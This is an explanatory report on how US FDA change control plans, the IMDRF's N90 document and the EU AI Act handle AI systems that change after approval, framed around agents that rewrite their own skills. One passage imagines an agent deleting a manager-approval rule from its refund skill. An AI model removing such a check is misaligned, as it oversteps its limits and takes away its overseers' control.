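# Predetermined change control plans for adaptive medical devices, and whether they fit AI agents that rewrite their own skills

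## Why are systems that change after approval a problem, for medical devices and for agents?

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lists the changes that a medical device's maker expects to make after the device goes on sale, and the tests that each change must pass. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the plan along with the device. If it authorizes both, the manufacturer may later make the listed changes without applying again. The FDA wrote its main guidance on such plans for devices that contain artificial intelligence, because their makers most want to keep changing them.

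Predetermined change control plans respond to the gap between the version of a system that was tested and the version in use. If the software changes in June, a trial from March is evidence about the June version only to the extent that the two versions behave alike, and nobody knows how far they do without checking again. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* that older device law left no room for such changes because it assumed that a regulator could establish safety at one fixed moment and that performance would then stay the same. Even a developer who recalibrates a model, adjusting its predicted risks to match the rates that doctors actually see, may not know whether this is maintenance or a modification that a regulator must review. AI agents that rewrite their own instructions create the same gap, often with no regulator involved.

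### How a device reaches the US market, and when a change sends it back

The FDA sorts devices by risk into three classes, with class I the lowest. According to *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (2026), many class I devices and some in class II need no review before sale. Most of the others take one of three routes. The most common is the 510(k) notification, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already lawfully on the market. If a new kind of device has no predicate and its risk is low or moderate, the manufacturer can ask for a De Novo classification, in which the FDA places the device in class I or II and, where the general rules are not enough, writes special controls for devices of that type. Class III devices generally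 need premarket approval (PMA), for which the manufacturer must supply evidence that the device is safe and effective in its own right. The FDA calls an application by any of these routes a marketing submission.

A manufacturer that changes an authorized device may have to make a new submission to the FDA. The agency's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), its guidance on plans for AI devices, restates the thresholds. The maker of a 510(k) device must file a new notification for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in the intended use, the medical purpose for which the FDA authorized the device. The threshold is lower for a PMA device, where, with some exceptions, any change that affects safety or effectiveness requires a supplement to the original application. Manufacturers record smaller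 changes in their own files, and PMA holders also report them to the FDA periodically.

Machine learning models, which derive their rules from data, cross these thresholds easily. The FDA expected in 2019 that many changes to such software would involve a new model design or retraining on new data, and that both would ordinarily need review. A manufacturer that retrained its model every quarter could have to file four submissions a year, even if each version only did the same job slightly better.

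### Locked and adaptive algorithms

The terms "locked" and "adaptive" come from the FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a discussion paper of April 2019. A locked algorithm gives the same result each time it receives the same input, and it does not change with use. A lookup table is locked, and so is a complex classifier from the time its developers stop training it until they release a new version. An adaptive algorithm changes its behavior through a defined learning process with two stages. It first learns, for example from new cases in its training data, and then updates, when the new version goes into use. It may give a different answer for the same scan after the update.

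"Locked" and "adaptive" mark the ends of a spectrum. Lee and colleagues call a system adaptive whether it adjusts itself in near real time or its developer retrains it in scheduled batches, and the 2024 guidance likewise covers both automatic software updates and updates that a person has to review. In practice, the market has stayed close to the locked end. Gerke and colleagues (2020), in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*, reported that every AI or machine learning product the FDA had reviewed until then was locked. By June 2026 the agency had authorized more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning, and Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, still describe them as generally locked once on sale.

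A model frozen after approval still matches what was approved, but its predictions can get worse as its surroundings change. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Lessons learned from misaligned algorithms* (2022) describes the decline of a model that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model began with an AUC of 0.73, meaning it had a 73% chance of ranking a random patient who developed sepsis above a random patient who did not (50% is no better than chance). By the end of 2015 its AUC had fallen below 0.60. It was predicting sepsis in patients who never developed it and missing others who became seriously ill. The model got worse because its surroundings had changed. In 2015 the hospital moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, the codes used to record patients' conditions,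 and the new edition added codes that bear on the risk of sepsis. The medical center also acquired several other hospitals during the same period. The model was an experiment, not a marketed device, but a locked device would have received the same unfamiliar codes.

Retraining might have fixed that model. But when an algorithm keeps learning, each update takes the product further from the version the FDA examined, so its approval goes out of date and the performance figures on its label describe an earlier version. Learning also doesn't guarantee improvement. A model that trains on one hospital's records can learn the mistakes in them, and better results for most patients can hide worse results for a few.

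### From a discussion paper to a statute

The FDA's answer was to review the changes before they happened. It had already tried the idea with some makers of gene-sequencing tests, and in the April 2019 paper it proposed a "predetermined change control plan" for AI software as a medical device (SaMD), meaning software that does a medical job without being part of a piece of hardware. At that time the plan had two parts. The "SaMD Pre-Specifications" described what the manufacturer intended the algorithm to become, which defined a "region of potential changes" around the original product. The "Algorithm Change Protocol" described the data and procedures the manufacturer would use for each step of the change. If a change stayed inside the region and followed the protocol, the manufacturer would only have to record it. If experience in use suggested a better plan for the same purpose, the agency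 might conduct a "focused review" of the plan alone.

A manufacturer might plan to extend its product to a new group of patients, or to take it from spotting early signs of a disease to helping with a definite diagnosis. But it could not plan to turn software that uses skin images to manage the healing of scars into software that diagnoses melanoma, because that would move from a non-serious condition to a critical one. The FDA also expected manufacturers to monitor performance in real use and report on it periodically. It proposed all of this only for discussion, and warned that it might need new legal authority to carry out the scheme in full.

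The FDA accepted a plan before it received that authority. In February 2020 it announced that it had authorized a cardiac ultrasound program whose manufacturer used one. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Covington, describes the policy of those years as emerging by precedent. After receiving hundreds of comments on its 2019 discussion paper, the agency used its January 2021 action plan for AI-based medical software to promise a draft guidance within the year. It published the draft in April 2023.

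By then Congress had settled the question of authority. On December 29, 2022, it added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (*Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*). Under this section a manufacturer needs no new 510(k) or PMA supplement for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has cleared or approved, whether or not the device uses AI. Two of its terms matter for anything that changes repeatedly. First, the FDA may accept a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer cannot sell a weak product on the promise of later repairs. Second, when the device serves as a predicate, the new device must be compared with the version that the FDA cleared or approved before any change under the plan. A later applicant therefore cannot rely on a modified version that the agency never examined by itself. The FDA may also require a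 plan to provide for notice if the device does not work as intended under it.

The guidance took two more years. In August 2024 the FDA issued a separate draft for devices without AI, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, and on December 4, 2024 it published the final guidance for devices with AI. By then the Pre-Specifications had become the Description of Modifications, the Change Protocol had become the Modification Protocol, and plans also included an Impact Assessment of benefits and risks. In that day's Federal Register, the FDA listed what it had clarified since the AI draft, including what labels and public summaries should disclose about a plan and how manufacturers should monitor a device after an update. The agency reissued the document as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025),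 on August 18 of that year according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The title did not change, so later writers cite either date. Neither version is binding, and a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the statute.

### The case against choosing between locked and adaptive

Academic criticism began within months of the discussion paper. In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, published in *Science*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) call the regulator's dilemma the "update problem". They argue that much of the benefit of medical AI lies in its capacity to keep evolving, and that a regulator who authorizes only the submitted version gives up that benefit. But they also warn that subtle updates, often unrecognized, can cause "large and costly mistakes", as quoted in *Continuous monitoring is necessary to reduce risk in AI*, a summary from INSEAD, the business school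 where two of the four authors taught.

Babic and colleagues argue that the distinction between locked and adaptive algorithms, and the FDA's approach to it, do not address the central risks. One is concept drift, in which the relation between inputs and outcome changes, as when a new treatment alters which patients deteriorate. Another is covariate shift, a change in the mix of patients or inputs that reaches the model, which is likely when a hospital acquires other hospitals. A third is instability, in which a model gives very different answers for similar patients. The first two can make a model less accurate even if nobody has changed it, and a change plan lists only the changes that the manufacturer makes. Babic and colleagues therefore want regulators to concentrate on continuous monitoring and spend less effort on plans written in advance.

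They are right about what a plan leaves out. Still, a manufacturer that learns from monitoring that its model is failing may lack permission to release the repair, and a plan provides that permission. The FDA had put monitoring into its proposal too, so the dispute is largely over where the effort should go. According to Afdideh and colleagues, Babic and others later reviewed the FDA's database of adverse events, covering 943 events across 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023, and judged the system insufficient for assessing whether the devices are safe and effective. The database collects individual incidents, and a slow loss of accuracy does not count as one. Gerke and colleagues add that an update is much harder to review if the regulator considers how the whole system of care, including clinicians, will perform with it, and not only how the software will.

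An agent is a language model that carries out multi-step tasks, using tools such as a web browser, with some independence from the person who set the task. Many agents use skills, which are stored sets of instructions or code that they load when a task needs them. A skill for handling refunds might contain the steps for looking up an order and a rule that a manager must approve large sums. A self-edit is a lasting change that the agent makes to its own skills, instructions, memory or surrounding code. If the agent deletes the manager's approval from the refund skill, it will behave differently on the next large refund, although the underlying language model has not changed since its developer tested it. The FDA's two categories fit such a case badly, and *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging* (2026) makes a similar criticism about medical systems that draw on outside knowledge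 and change when the source does. Device regulators already face this problem, because they must vouch for a product whose later versions they will not individually see. They have accepted change plans since 2020 and have had a statute for them since 2022, so there is a worked example to start from when deciding what an agent may change in itself.

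## What does a predetermined change control plan contain, and what does it permit?

In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make (the Description of Modifications), explains how it will make and test each one (the Modification Protocol), and weighs their benefits and risks (the Impact Assessment). The manufacturer files the plan as a separate section of its marketing submission. The FDA authorizes the plan only if the device, with every planned change included, would meet the usual standard for that type of submission. The agency described the three parts in its December 2024 guidance on AI devices, and its officials took manufacturers' questions a month later in a webinar, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025).

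Plans are optional. A manufacturer can instead file a new submission for every significant change, and may do so even for a change its plan covers.

### Which changes belong in a plan

The FDA reserves plans for changes that would otherwise need a new submission. Section 515C, the 2022 statute on plans, requires every change to keep the device within its intended use and, for a device on the 510(k) route, substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA believes changes should generally also stay within the indications for use, meaning the particular conditions and patients for which the manufacturer offers the device, because it would find most new indications hard to judge in advance. It may make an exception for a small addition, such as use with one more compatible component.

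Within those limits, the FDA wants a short list of specific changes, each of which the manufacturer can test. A manufacturer might retrain its model on more data of the same type to make it more accurate. It might let the model accept new inputs, such as images from another maker's scanner or the patient's age. Or it might improve performance for a subgroup of the device's existing patients once the manufacturer has enough data on them. The FDA doesn't offer these as a complete list, and it warns that a change that suits one device's plan may not suit another's.

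In the webinar, one participant asked whether the maker of an authorized program without AI could use a plan to retrain it with AI methods. MiRa Jacobs, who directs the FDA's digital health policy division, said it would depend on the device. Her colleague Nicholas Petrick thought it would be "a little bit problematic", because the studies behind the original program might differ greatly from those an AI version would need. Another participant asked whether a manufacturer that tests a planned change on patients needs the FDA's permission for a clinical investigation. Aneesh Deoras, also of the FDA, said it would vary, but that a change risky enough to need such permission would probably be too significant for a plan.

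### The Description of Modifications

The FDA's guidance ends with six hypothetical devices, the first of which is monitoring software for intensive care. The software reads signals such as a patient's electrocardiogram and blood pressure, and it sounds an alarm when its model detects the onset of physiologic instability. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms, but it must do so without missing many more patients in danger. Its plan therefore sets two targets. The false alarm rate must fall significantly, and the sensitivity, which is the share of true onsets that the software detects, may drop below the original device's only by less than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin. The FDA uses the placeholders y% for the baseline and z% for the margin, but notes that a real plan should give specific criteria whenever possible.

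Besides the targets, a full Description of Modifications gives the manufacturer's reason for changing each part of the software, and it may point to the sections of the label that each change will affect. It also states how often the manufacturer expects to update the device, whether a person or the software itself will make the updates, and whether every copy of the device will receive the same ones. A promise to "improve the model over time" would not qualify because it is too vague to test.

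### The Modification Protocol

The FDA divides the Modification Protocol into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, and wants the manufacturer to cover all four for every listed change.

Data management begins with separating three data sets: training data to build a model, tuning data to choose among a few candidate models, and test data to estimate how well the finished one performs. The FDA expects the manufacturer to keep the test data away from its developers and generally to collect them at different sites from the training and tuning data. A manufacturer that plans to reuse a test set must explain how it will stop its developers from learning too much about it. The protocol also describes which patients the new data will cover, how newer cases will replace old ones as medical practice changes, and how the manufacturer will determine the correct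 answer for each case, a method the FDA calls the reference standard. For the intensive care monitor, the reference standard might be the verdict of several specialists who read each patient's record afterwards.

In the retraining component, the manufacturer identifies the parts of the software that may change. It might adjust only some of the model's coefficients, or it might alter the architecture, and it must justify each architectural change. It also names what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data, a set date or an observed drift in the data.

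For performance evaluation, the manufacturer commits to its metrics, study design, statistical tests and acceptance criteria before it has a new version to test. The acceptance criteria are the thresholds that a changed device must meet before release. The manufacturer then compares each new version with both the original device and the most recent version, because comparing it with the most recent version alone could let the device decline in small steps, each within the margin. The manufacturer must also check the features it did not mean to change, including any hardware that the software drives.

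Suppose, using invented figures, that the monitor's baseline sensitivity is 90% and the margin is two percentage points, so the manufacturer must show a sensitivity above 88%. An observed figure above 88% isn't enough, because the test set is only a sample of the patients the device will monitor. If the new version detects 895 of 1,000 onsets, or 89.5%, the 95% confidence interval for its true sensitivity runs from about 87.6% to 91.4%, and the version fails because the lower end is below 88%. If it detects 2,685 of 3,000, also 89.5%, the interval starts at about 88.4% and the version passes. This calculation treats the baseline as exactly known, but in practice a manufacturer would probably run both versions on the same cases. Because the size of the test set can decide the result, the FDA asks how the manufacturer will choose it.

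Update procedures cover the release and what follows it. Among other things, the FDA asks whether users can read the new label before installing an update, whether they can refuse the update, how the manufacturer will track adverse events for each version, and whether it has a plan to return devices to an earlier version. The label should state that the device has an authorized plan and describe the changes made so far. It should leave out changes that have not reached users, because describing them could be misleading. The FDA also recommends that a device's public summary describe the planned changes, the tests and the performance requirements. But the manufacturer may withhold trade secrets, so an outsider might learn that a margin exists but not its size.

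The FDA suggests connecting the plan's first two parts with a traceability table that has a row for each change and a column for each component of the protocol. An empty cell shows a reviewer that nobody has arranged to test that change. The three changes in the FDA's sample table share one update procedure, but each has its own retraining method and performance evaluation.

The manufacturer's workload per change does not shrink much under such a protocol. One of the FDA's stated goals is for the manufacturer to generate the same information it would otherwise have submitted and keep it in its own records. The manufacturer no longer has to wait for a decision, but the FDA loses the chance to read the results before the new version reaches patients. The agency therefore relies heavily on the manufacturer's quality system, the required procedures for designing products, approving changes and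 correcting faults. If a PMA applicant's manufacturing does not conform to the quality rules, the FDA must refuse the plan. On the 510(k) route, it may withhold clearance only if the failure to conform could present a serious risk to health.

### The Impact Assessment

In the Impact Assessment, the manufacturer compares the unmodified device with versions that each contain one of the changes. It discusses the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of unintended bias, and explains how the tests in the protocol will keep the device safe and effective. It then considers how the changes might affect one another and their combined effect on the device.

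The benefit of the monitor's update is that staff who hear fewer false alarms have more reason to respond to the next one. The main risk is that the retrained model will miss some onsets that the original would have caught. The margin limits that loss for patients as a whole, but not for any one group. A model that improved on heart patients and declined on patients with sepsis could still pass, so the manufacturer would need to test the high-risk subgroups separately, as the FDA advises. If the plan also allowed a new brand of blood pressure sensor, the assessment would have to consider whether the retrained model had learned from that sensor's readings.

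The manufacturer writes the plan before any changed version exists, so the assessment is a forecast, and it covers only some of the possible combinations. Five independent changes allow 32 versions of a device, counting the original. The FDA asks the manufacturer to analyze each change alone and all five together, and to discuss how they interact. Testing each version before release partly makes up for the missing combinations, because the manufacturer then examines the one it has built. The number of possible versions is still a good argument for the FDA's preference for short lists of changes.

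### Inside the plan and outside it

When a manufacturer has a change ready, it checks whether the Description of Modifications includes the change and whether it has followed the methods and met the specifications in the Modification Protocol. If both are true, it releases the change and files a record. Otherwise the ordinary rules apply, and the manufacturer will usually need a new submission, because plans contain only changes that would need one without a plan.

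In one scenario for the monitor, the manufacturer collects data and retrains the model as the protocol prescribes. False alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within the margin. The manufacturer updates the label, informs users and releases the new version without asking the FDA.

In the other scenario, retraining produces a model with the same sensitivity and the same false alarm rate as before, but the manufacturer notices that it can now predict instability before it begins. It would like to add this to the device's indications for use. A hospital would surely welcome the warning, yet the manufacturer needs a new submission. Its plan contained no methods for testing a prediction about the future, so nobody has agreed how early a warning must come to be useful, or how many wrong warnings are acceptable. The model acquired the ability through a kind of retraining that the plan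 allowed, but the plan did not allow the manufacturer to market it. (The new version would also have failed the plan's own criterion, which required fewer false alarms.)

The FDA's five other hypothetical devices follow the same pattern.

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Software that analyzes skin lesions for primary care providers | Use on phones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification | Use of heat-sensing cameras; a version for patients |
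| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition, adapted to each site | The same retraining, tested with a different reference standard |
| Assistant for shoulder ultrasound | More accurate detection of abnormalities | A claim of better performance in some of the children already covered |
| X-ray software that flags misplaced feeding tubes | Higher sensitivity; more compatible X-ray machines | A new function that detects a collapsed lung |
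| Imaging system, used with a drug, that highlights possible cancers | Faster detection, with floors for sensitivity and specificity | Patients outside the intended population; a new dose of the drug |

The ultrasound case shows that a change can stay within the intended use and still need a submission. The device's patients already included children, the shoulder was the same, and the new version performed better, but the manufacturer had not listed the claim in its plan. In the ventilator case, the manufacturer had listed the change but needed a submission because it could not use the reference standard it had promised.

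### Failed tests and deviations

The FDA expects every protocol to state what happens when a changed device misses its acceptance criteria. If the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it records the failure and does not release the change. It may test again if a root cause analysis shows that the failure was unrelated to the plan, for example because a technician loaded the wrong files. The manufacturer makes this judgment alone, and the FDA states no limit on the number of repeat tests. A company under pressure to release could find reasons to keep testing, and each repeat test gives a poor version another chance to pass by luck.

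The FDA says a deviation occurs when a manufacturer does not or cannot follow its plan. Its examples include failures in data management or retraining and failure to meet the performance criteria. The last example is loosely worded, because a manufacturer that shelves a version that fails the criteria is following its protocol. If the manufacturer releases the failed version anyway, its device would generally count as adulterated and misbranded under federal law, and the FDA could respond with a seizure or an injunction. If a manufacturer believes its departure from the plan is not significant, the agency strongly encourages it to discuss the matter with the reviewers.

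### Changing the plan, and keeping track of versions

A manufacturer usually needs FDA review to change its plan. A looser margin or an extra planned change would alter what the company may do to the device without review, so the agency treats most revisions as significant changes to the device. The manufacturer files a new submission containing the revised plan, preferably with the edits marked. If the device has barely changed since its last authorization, the FDA concentrates on the plan. For a 510(k) device, the manufacturer may be able to use a Special 510(k), a shorter procedure for changes to a company's own product. It generally cannot use one to obtain its first plan. Jessica Paulsen, who oversees digital health in the FDA's device evaluation office, explained in the webinar that a first plan may contain too much to review that way.

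The manufacturer also needs a new submission to add a plan to a device already on sale. The FDA authorizes each plan for a specific version of the device. If the manufacturer makes a significant change outside the plan, the submission for that change must include the plan again, or the new version will have no plan.

Each device may have only one authorized plan at a time, and the FDA cites the plan's title and version number in its letter of authorization. Plans often go through several drafts during review, so one webinar participant asked whether a company's first authorized plan might be called "version 9" and confuse people reading the label. Jacobs replied that the FDA doesn't prescribe a numbering system, as long as the agency and the manufacturer both know which version it authorized. If they cannot fix a plan's problems, the manufacturer can withdraw the plan and the FDA may authorize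 the device without it.

### Automatic, global and local updates

The FDA says it will consider plans for continuous learning, meaning updates that software makes by itself. It notes that such updates are more complex and suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails" for what an automatic update may do, but it gives no example of a boundary. In all six of its hypothetical devices, the manufacturer does the retraining and testing. The agency advises companies that want automatic updates to consult its reviewers before they apply, as Petrick also did in the webinar.

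Several steps of the protocol would be hard to automate. Specialists may have to judge new cases before they can be used as test data, and somebody has to decide whether a failed test reflects a bad model or a technical fault. The FDA allows a mixture of automatic and manual steps, so a manufacturer could let software retrain the model and leave these decisions to its staff, but the device could then learn only as fast as people can check the changes.

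The manufacturer must also choose between global and local updates. A global update gives every copy of the device the same new version. A local update gives a hospital or even a single patient its own version, and the manufacturer must describe the local conditions that would justify it. In the FDA's ventilator software example, the manufacturer retrains the software to suit particular sites, releases the result only there, and changes the label to explain how the model accounts for local experience.

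A local version may serve its patients better, but the manufacturer has fewer cases to show that it does. In the invented example of the monitor, a version that detects 89.5% of onsets needs a test set of about 1,600 onsets to clear the 88% threshold, and a single hospital might take years to collect that many. The manufacturer must also keep track of many versions at once. The FDA therefore expects labels to cover site-specific changes, and it accepts that companies may monitor local and global updates differently.

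### How a changed device serves as a predicate

Section 515C requires a later applicant to compare its device with the predicate as it was before any change under the plan. Suppose company A sells a monitor that the FDA cleared at 90% sensitivity, and A has since raised the sensitivity to 94% under its plan. Company B must compare its monitor with A's original 90% version, even if A no longer sells that version.

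The rule prevents performance from declining gradually from one device to the next. Without it, A might use a two-point margin to drop to 88%, B might then show that its monitor was equivalent to A's current one, and B might use its own margin to reach 86%. The FDA would never have examined the 88% version on which B's clearance relied. The drawback is that B can sell a monitor clearly worse than the one A's customers now use.

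The comparison with the original version also applies when A files its next 510(k). The modified device can serve as a predicate once the FDA has cleared a submission that includes the changes. In that review, the agency looks at the device's current characteristics and performance but does not intend to re-examine whether each change made under the plan was adequate. A change can therefore become part of a predicate without any reviewer having separately judged the evidence for it. The FDA also treats the plan as one of the device's technological characteristics, so reviewers consider it when they compare two devices.

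### The August 2025 reissue

When the FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025, it removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy, according to The FDA Group's *RA/QA News Roll* (2025), a trade newsletter. The 2024 text had taken its definitions of AI and machine learning from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It had also drawn on the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* for its principles and for a longer list of patient characteristics, such as disability and religion, that manufacturers might consider in their data.

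The procedure appears to be unchanged in the reissued guidance. According to a law firm's alert, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the reissued document covers the same three routes to market, the duties on labeling and quality systems, the changes that still need a new submission, and the example scenarios.

### From five principles to an international document

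In 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency agreed on five guiding principles in FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. Under these principles, plans should be focused and bounded, risk-based, evidence-based, transparent, and designed with the product's whole life in mind. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators try to align their rules, kept all five headings in its final document N90, *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), and widened the principles' scope from machine learning devices to all medical software.

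N90 has the same three-part plan as the FDA's guidance, but the IMDRF calls the Description of Modifications the "Description of Changes" and the Modification Protocol the "Change Plan". The Change Plan has two main components, performance evaluation and update procedures. It has no separate component for retraining, presumably because much medical software never learns from data. The IMDRF is more specific than the FDA about acceptance criteria, which it says should be quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful.

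In 2023, the three agencies were firmer about failed changes than the IMDRF is in N90. Their first principle included "mechanisms to detect and revert or stop implementation" of a change that misses its performance criteria. The IMDRF expects a mechanism that keeps a failing change from release, but for problems that appear after release, it notes only that a manufacturer may need to take steps to remedy them. The difference matters most for automatic updates, which can reach patients before anyone notices a fault.

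The IMDRF lets manufacturers propose automatic, manual or mixed changes, and counts a step as manual if it depends on a decision by the user, manufacturer, hospital, healthcare provider or patient. It also accepts local changes, which apply to a single institution or patient, and suggests that the Change Plan describe how the manufacturer and the hospital will work together. But it warns that manufacturers must consider carefully how local and global changes interact. If a hospital has its own version of a model, a later global update might erase the local adjustment or combine with it in an untested way. Some jurisdictions may not allow local changes.

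The IMDRF also notes that a submission with a plan takes companies longer to prepare, which can delay their first sales. Regulators need more effort to review it, and in some places their statutory deadline is the same with or without a plan. The IMDRF suggests that a manufacturer could launch its device without a plan and add one when it first applies to change the product. It also says plans can "redistribute risks across the lifecycle" of a product, so it wants manufacturers to keep monitoring the accumulated changes and to confirm that the evidence still supports the intended use.

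A plan accepted in one country also may not be usable in another. Countries differ on which changes need a new submission, and therefore on which changes are useful to include in a plan. Some countries do not accept plans at all. Most of those that do will want a company to apply again when it revises its plan, though some may allow minor revisions without a new application. In some jurisdictions, manufacturers certify certain devices themselves, so no regulator authorizes the plan in advance. The IMDRF makes the manufacturer responsible for ensuring that its plan is compatible with self-certification.

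## What may a continuously learning system change under the EU AI Act?

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 allows a learning system to change after release if its provider described the changes beforehand. A provider is a company that develops an AI system and releases it under its own name. A deployer is an organization that uses the system in its work, such as a hospital or an employer. The rule is similar to the FDA's, but the Act covers many kinds of AI, so it applies to software that ranks job applicants as well as software that analyzes scans.

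The rule applies only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under EU product law, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education, policing or border control. Before release, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, documentation, human oversight and accuracy.

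### Substantial modification

The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the Act's current wording. Under Article 3(23), a change to a system already on the market or in use is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, even if the same deployer keeps using it.

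On a literal reading, an unplanned change that greatly improves accuracy might count as a substantial modification, because the change only has to affect compliance, not worsen it. A change planned in the first assessment is never a substantial modification, whether the system learns by itself or the provider retrains it by hand every quarter.

The concept of substantial modification comes from older EU product law. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a June 2026 paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE (Centre on Regulation in Europe), reduces the older test to a rule of thumb. A modification is substantial if it takes the product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, and calls for new protective measures. Under the Commission's Blue Guide to product rules, manufacturers need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification did not affect.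 That could make a second assessment much cheaper than the first, but the provider of a neural network may struggle to show which aspects retraining did not affect.

A deployer or anyone else who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider under Article 25 and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider is no longer responsible for that particular system, but it must cooperate with the new provider, for example by sharing documentation and known ways the system fails.

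### The exemption for systems that continue to learn

Under Article 43(4), changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn after release, and to its performance, are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the time of the initial conformity assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Point 2(f) of Annex IV requires the provider to describe in detail the changes and the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant while it changes. Under point 2(g), the provider must also document its testing, including for the planned changes, with signed and dated reports.

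The Act's preamble explains the exemption in numbered paragraphs called recitals, which guide interpretation but are not binding by themselves. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, the exemption depends on the provider having "pre-determined" the changes and on someone having assessed them during the conformity assessment. Article 43(4) doesn't mention the second condition. A provider that described future learning only vaguely and never examined its consequences might satisfy the wording of the article, but it would have a weak case under the recital.

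Planned changes already fall outside Article 3(23), so the separate exemption for learning systems in Article 43(4) is probably there to give providers certainty. A provider that trains a new version decides what to release, so it can compare the release with its plan. If the system updates itself in use, the provider may never make such a decision, and without Article 43(4) it could not be sure that the plan covered each update.

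Article 13(3)(c) also requires the provider to describe the planned changes in the instructions for use, so the deployer learns in advance how the system may change. By contrast, a manufacturer regulated by the FDA may withhold details of its plan as trade secrets.

The exemption removes only the need for a new conformity assessment. The system must still meet the Act's requirements, and two of them are hard to meet when the system keeps learning. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life. It also requires the provider to declare that level in the instructions. As the system learns, the declared figure will describe an earlier version unless the provider keeps measuring accuracy and updating the figure.

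The other demanding requirement concerns feedback loops, in which a system's outputs shape the inputs from which it later learns. Suppose hiring software ranks applicants from one university slightly too low. Recruiters interview fewer of them, so fewer are hired, and the software then learns from the hiring records that applicants from that university rarely succeed. Under Article 15(4), the provider must develop a learning system so as to eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and must take measures against any loops that remain. This duty applies even if the provider declared the learning in advance. Article 15(5) adds protection against outsiders who tamper with training data, since they could use that data to change the system.

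### Who checks the declared changes

Article 43(2) prescribes internal control, in which the provider checks its own compliance, for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment, education and law enforcement. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, compares the technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring match the documentation. No outside body reads the description of planned changes before release. A national authority may ask for the documentation later, and the provider must keep it for ten years.

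The remaining area is biometrics, such as face recognition. A provider may use internal control there only if it has fully applied harmonised standards (European technical standards that the EU recognizes as a way to comply) or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it must have the system assessed by a notified body, an organization that a member state has designated for this work. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, on quality management. Unless more follow, biometric providers will need a notified body.

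When a notified body has certified a biometric system, the provider must tell it about any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The body then decides whether the change requires a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. This rule, in point 4.7 of Annex VII, has no stated exception for planned changes. The body would presumably respect the exemption in Article 43(4), but it might still expect the provider to report the change.

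Medical devices follow the procedure in device law, and the notified body that assesses the device also checks it against the AI requirements. The body may ask for more evidence or tests, and may run its own tests if the manufacturer's are unsatisfactory. An outside body therefore reviews the list of planned changes for a medical device that keeps learning, but not for a hiring tool that does the same.

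### The 2026 amendments

None of this applies yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices.

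The postponement covers the Act's sections on classification, requirements and providers' duties, but not the section that contains Article 43. The exemption for learning systems has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it has no practical effect yet, because no system is high-risk until the classification rules apply.

Systems released before those dates stay outside the high-risk rules until their designs change significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Recital 177 of the Act equates a significant change with a substantial modification. A hiring tool released in 2027, for example, will not have had an initial conformity assessment under the Act, so its provider cannot have planned any changes in one. If the tool keeps learning in 2028, the provider may have trouble showing that the resulting changes have not brought it under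 the high-risk rules.

Medical devices still fall directly under the high-risk rules. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that negotiators rejected a proposal to move them to the part of Annex I where only a few of the Act's articles apply. Instead, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where device law already protects people at least as well, and it may limit the corresponding duties under the Act, including those on documentation, feedback loops and responsibility for modified systems. Article 43 isn't among the provisions it may limit, so the rule on new assessments and the exemption for learning will stay in place for devices.

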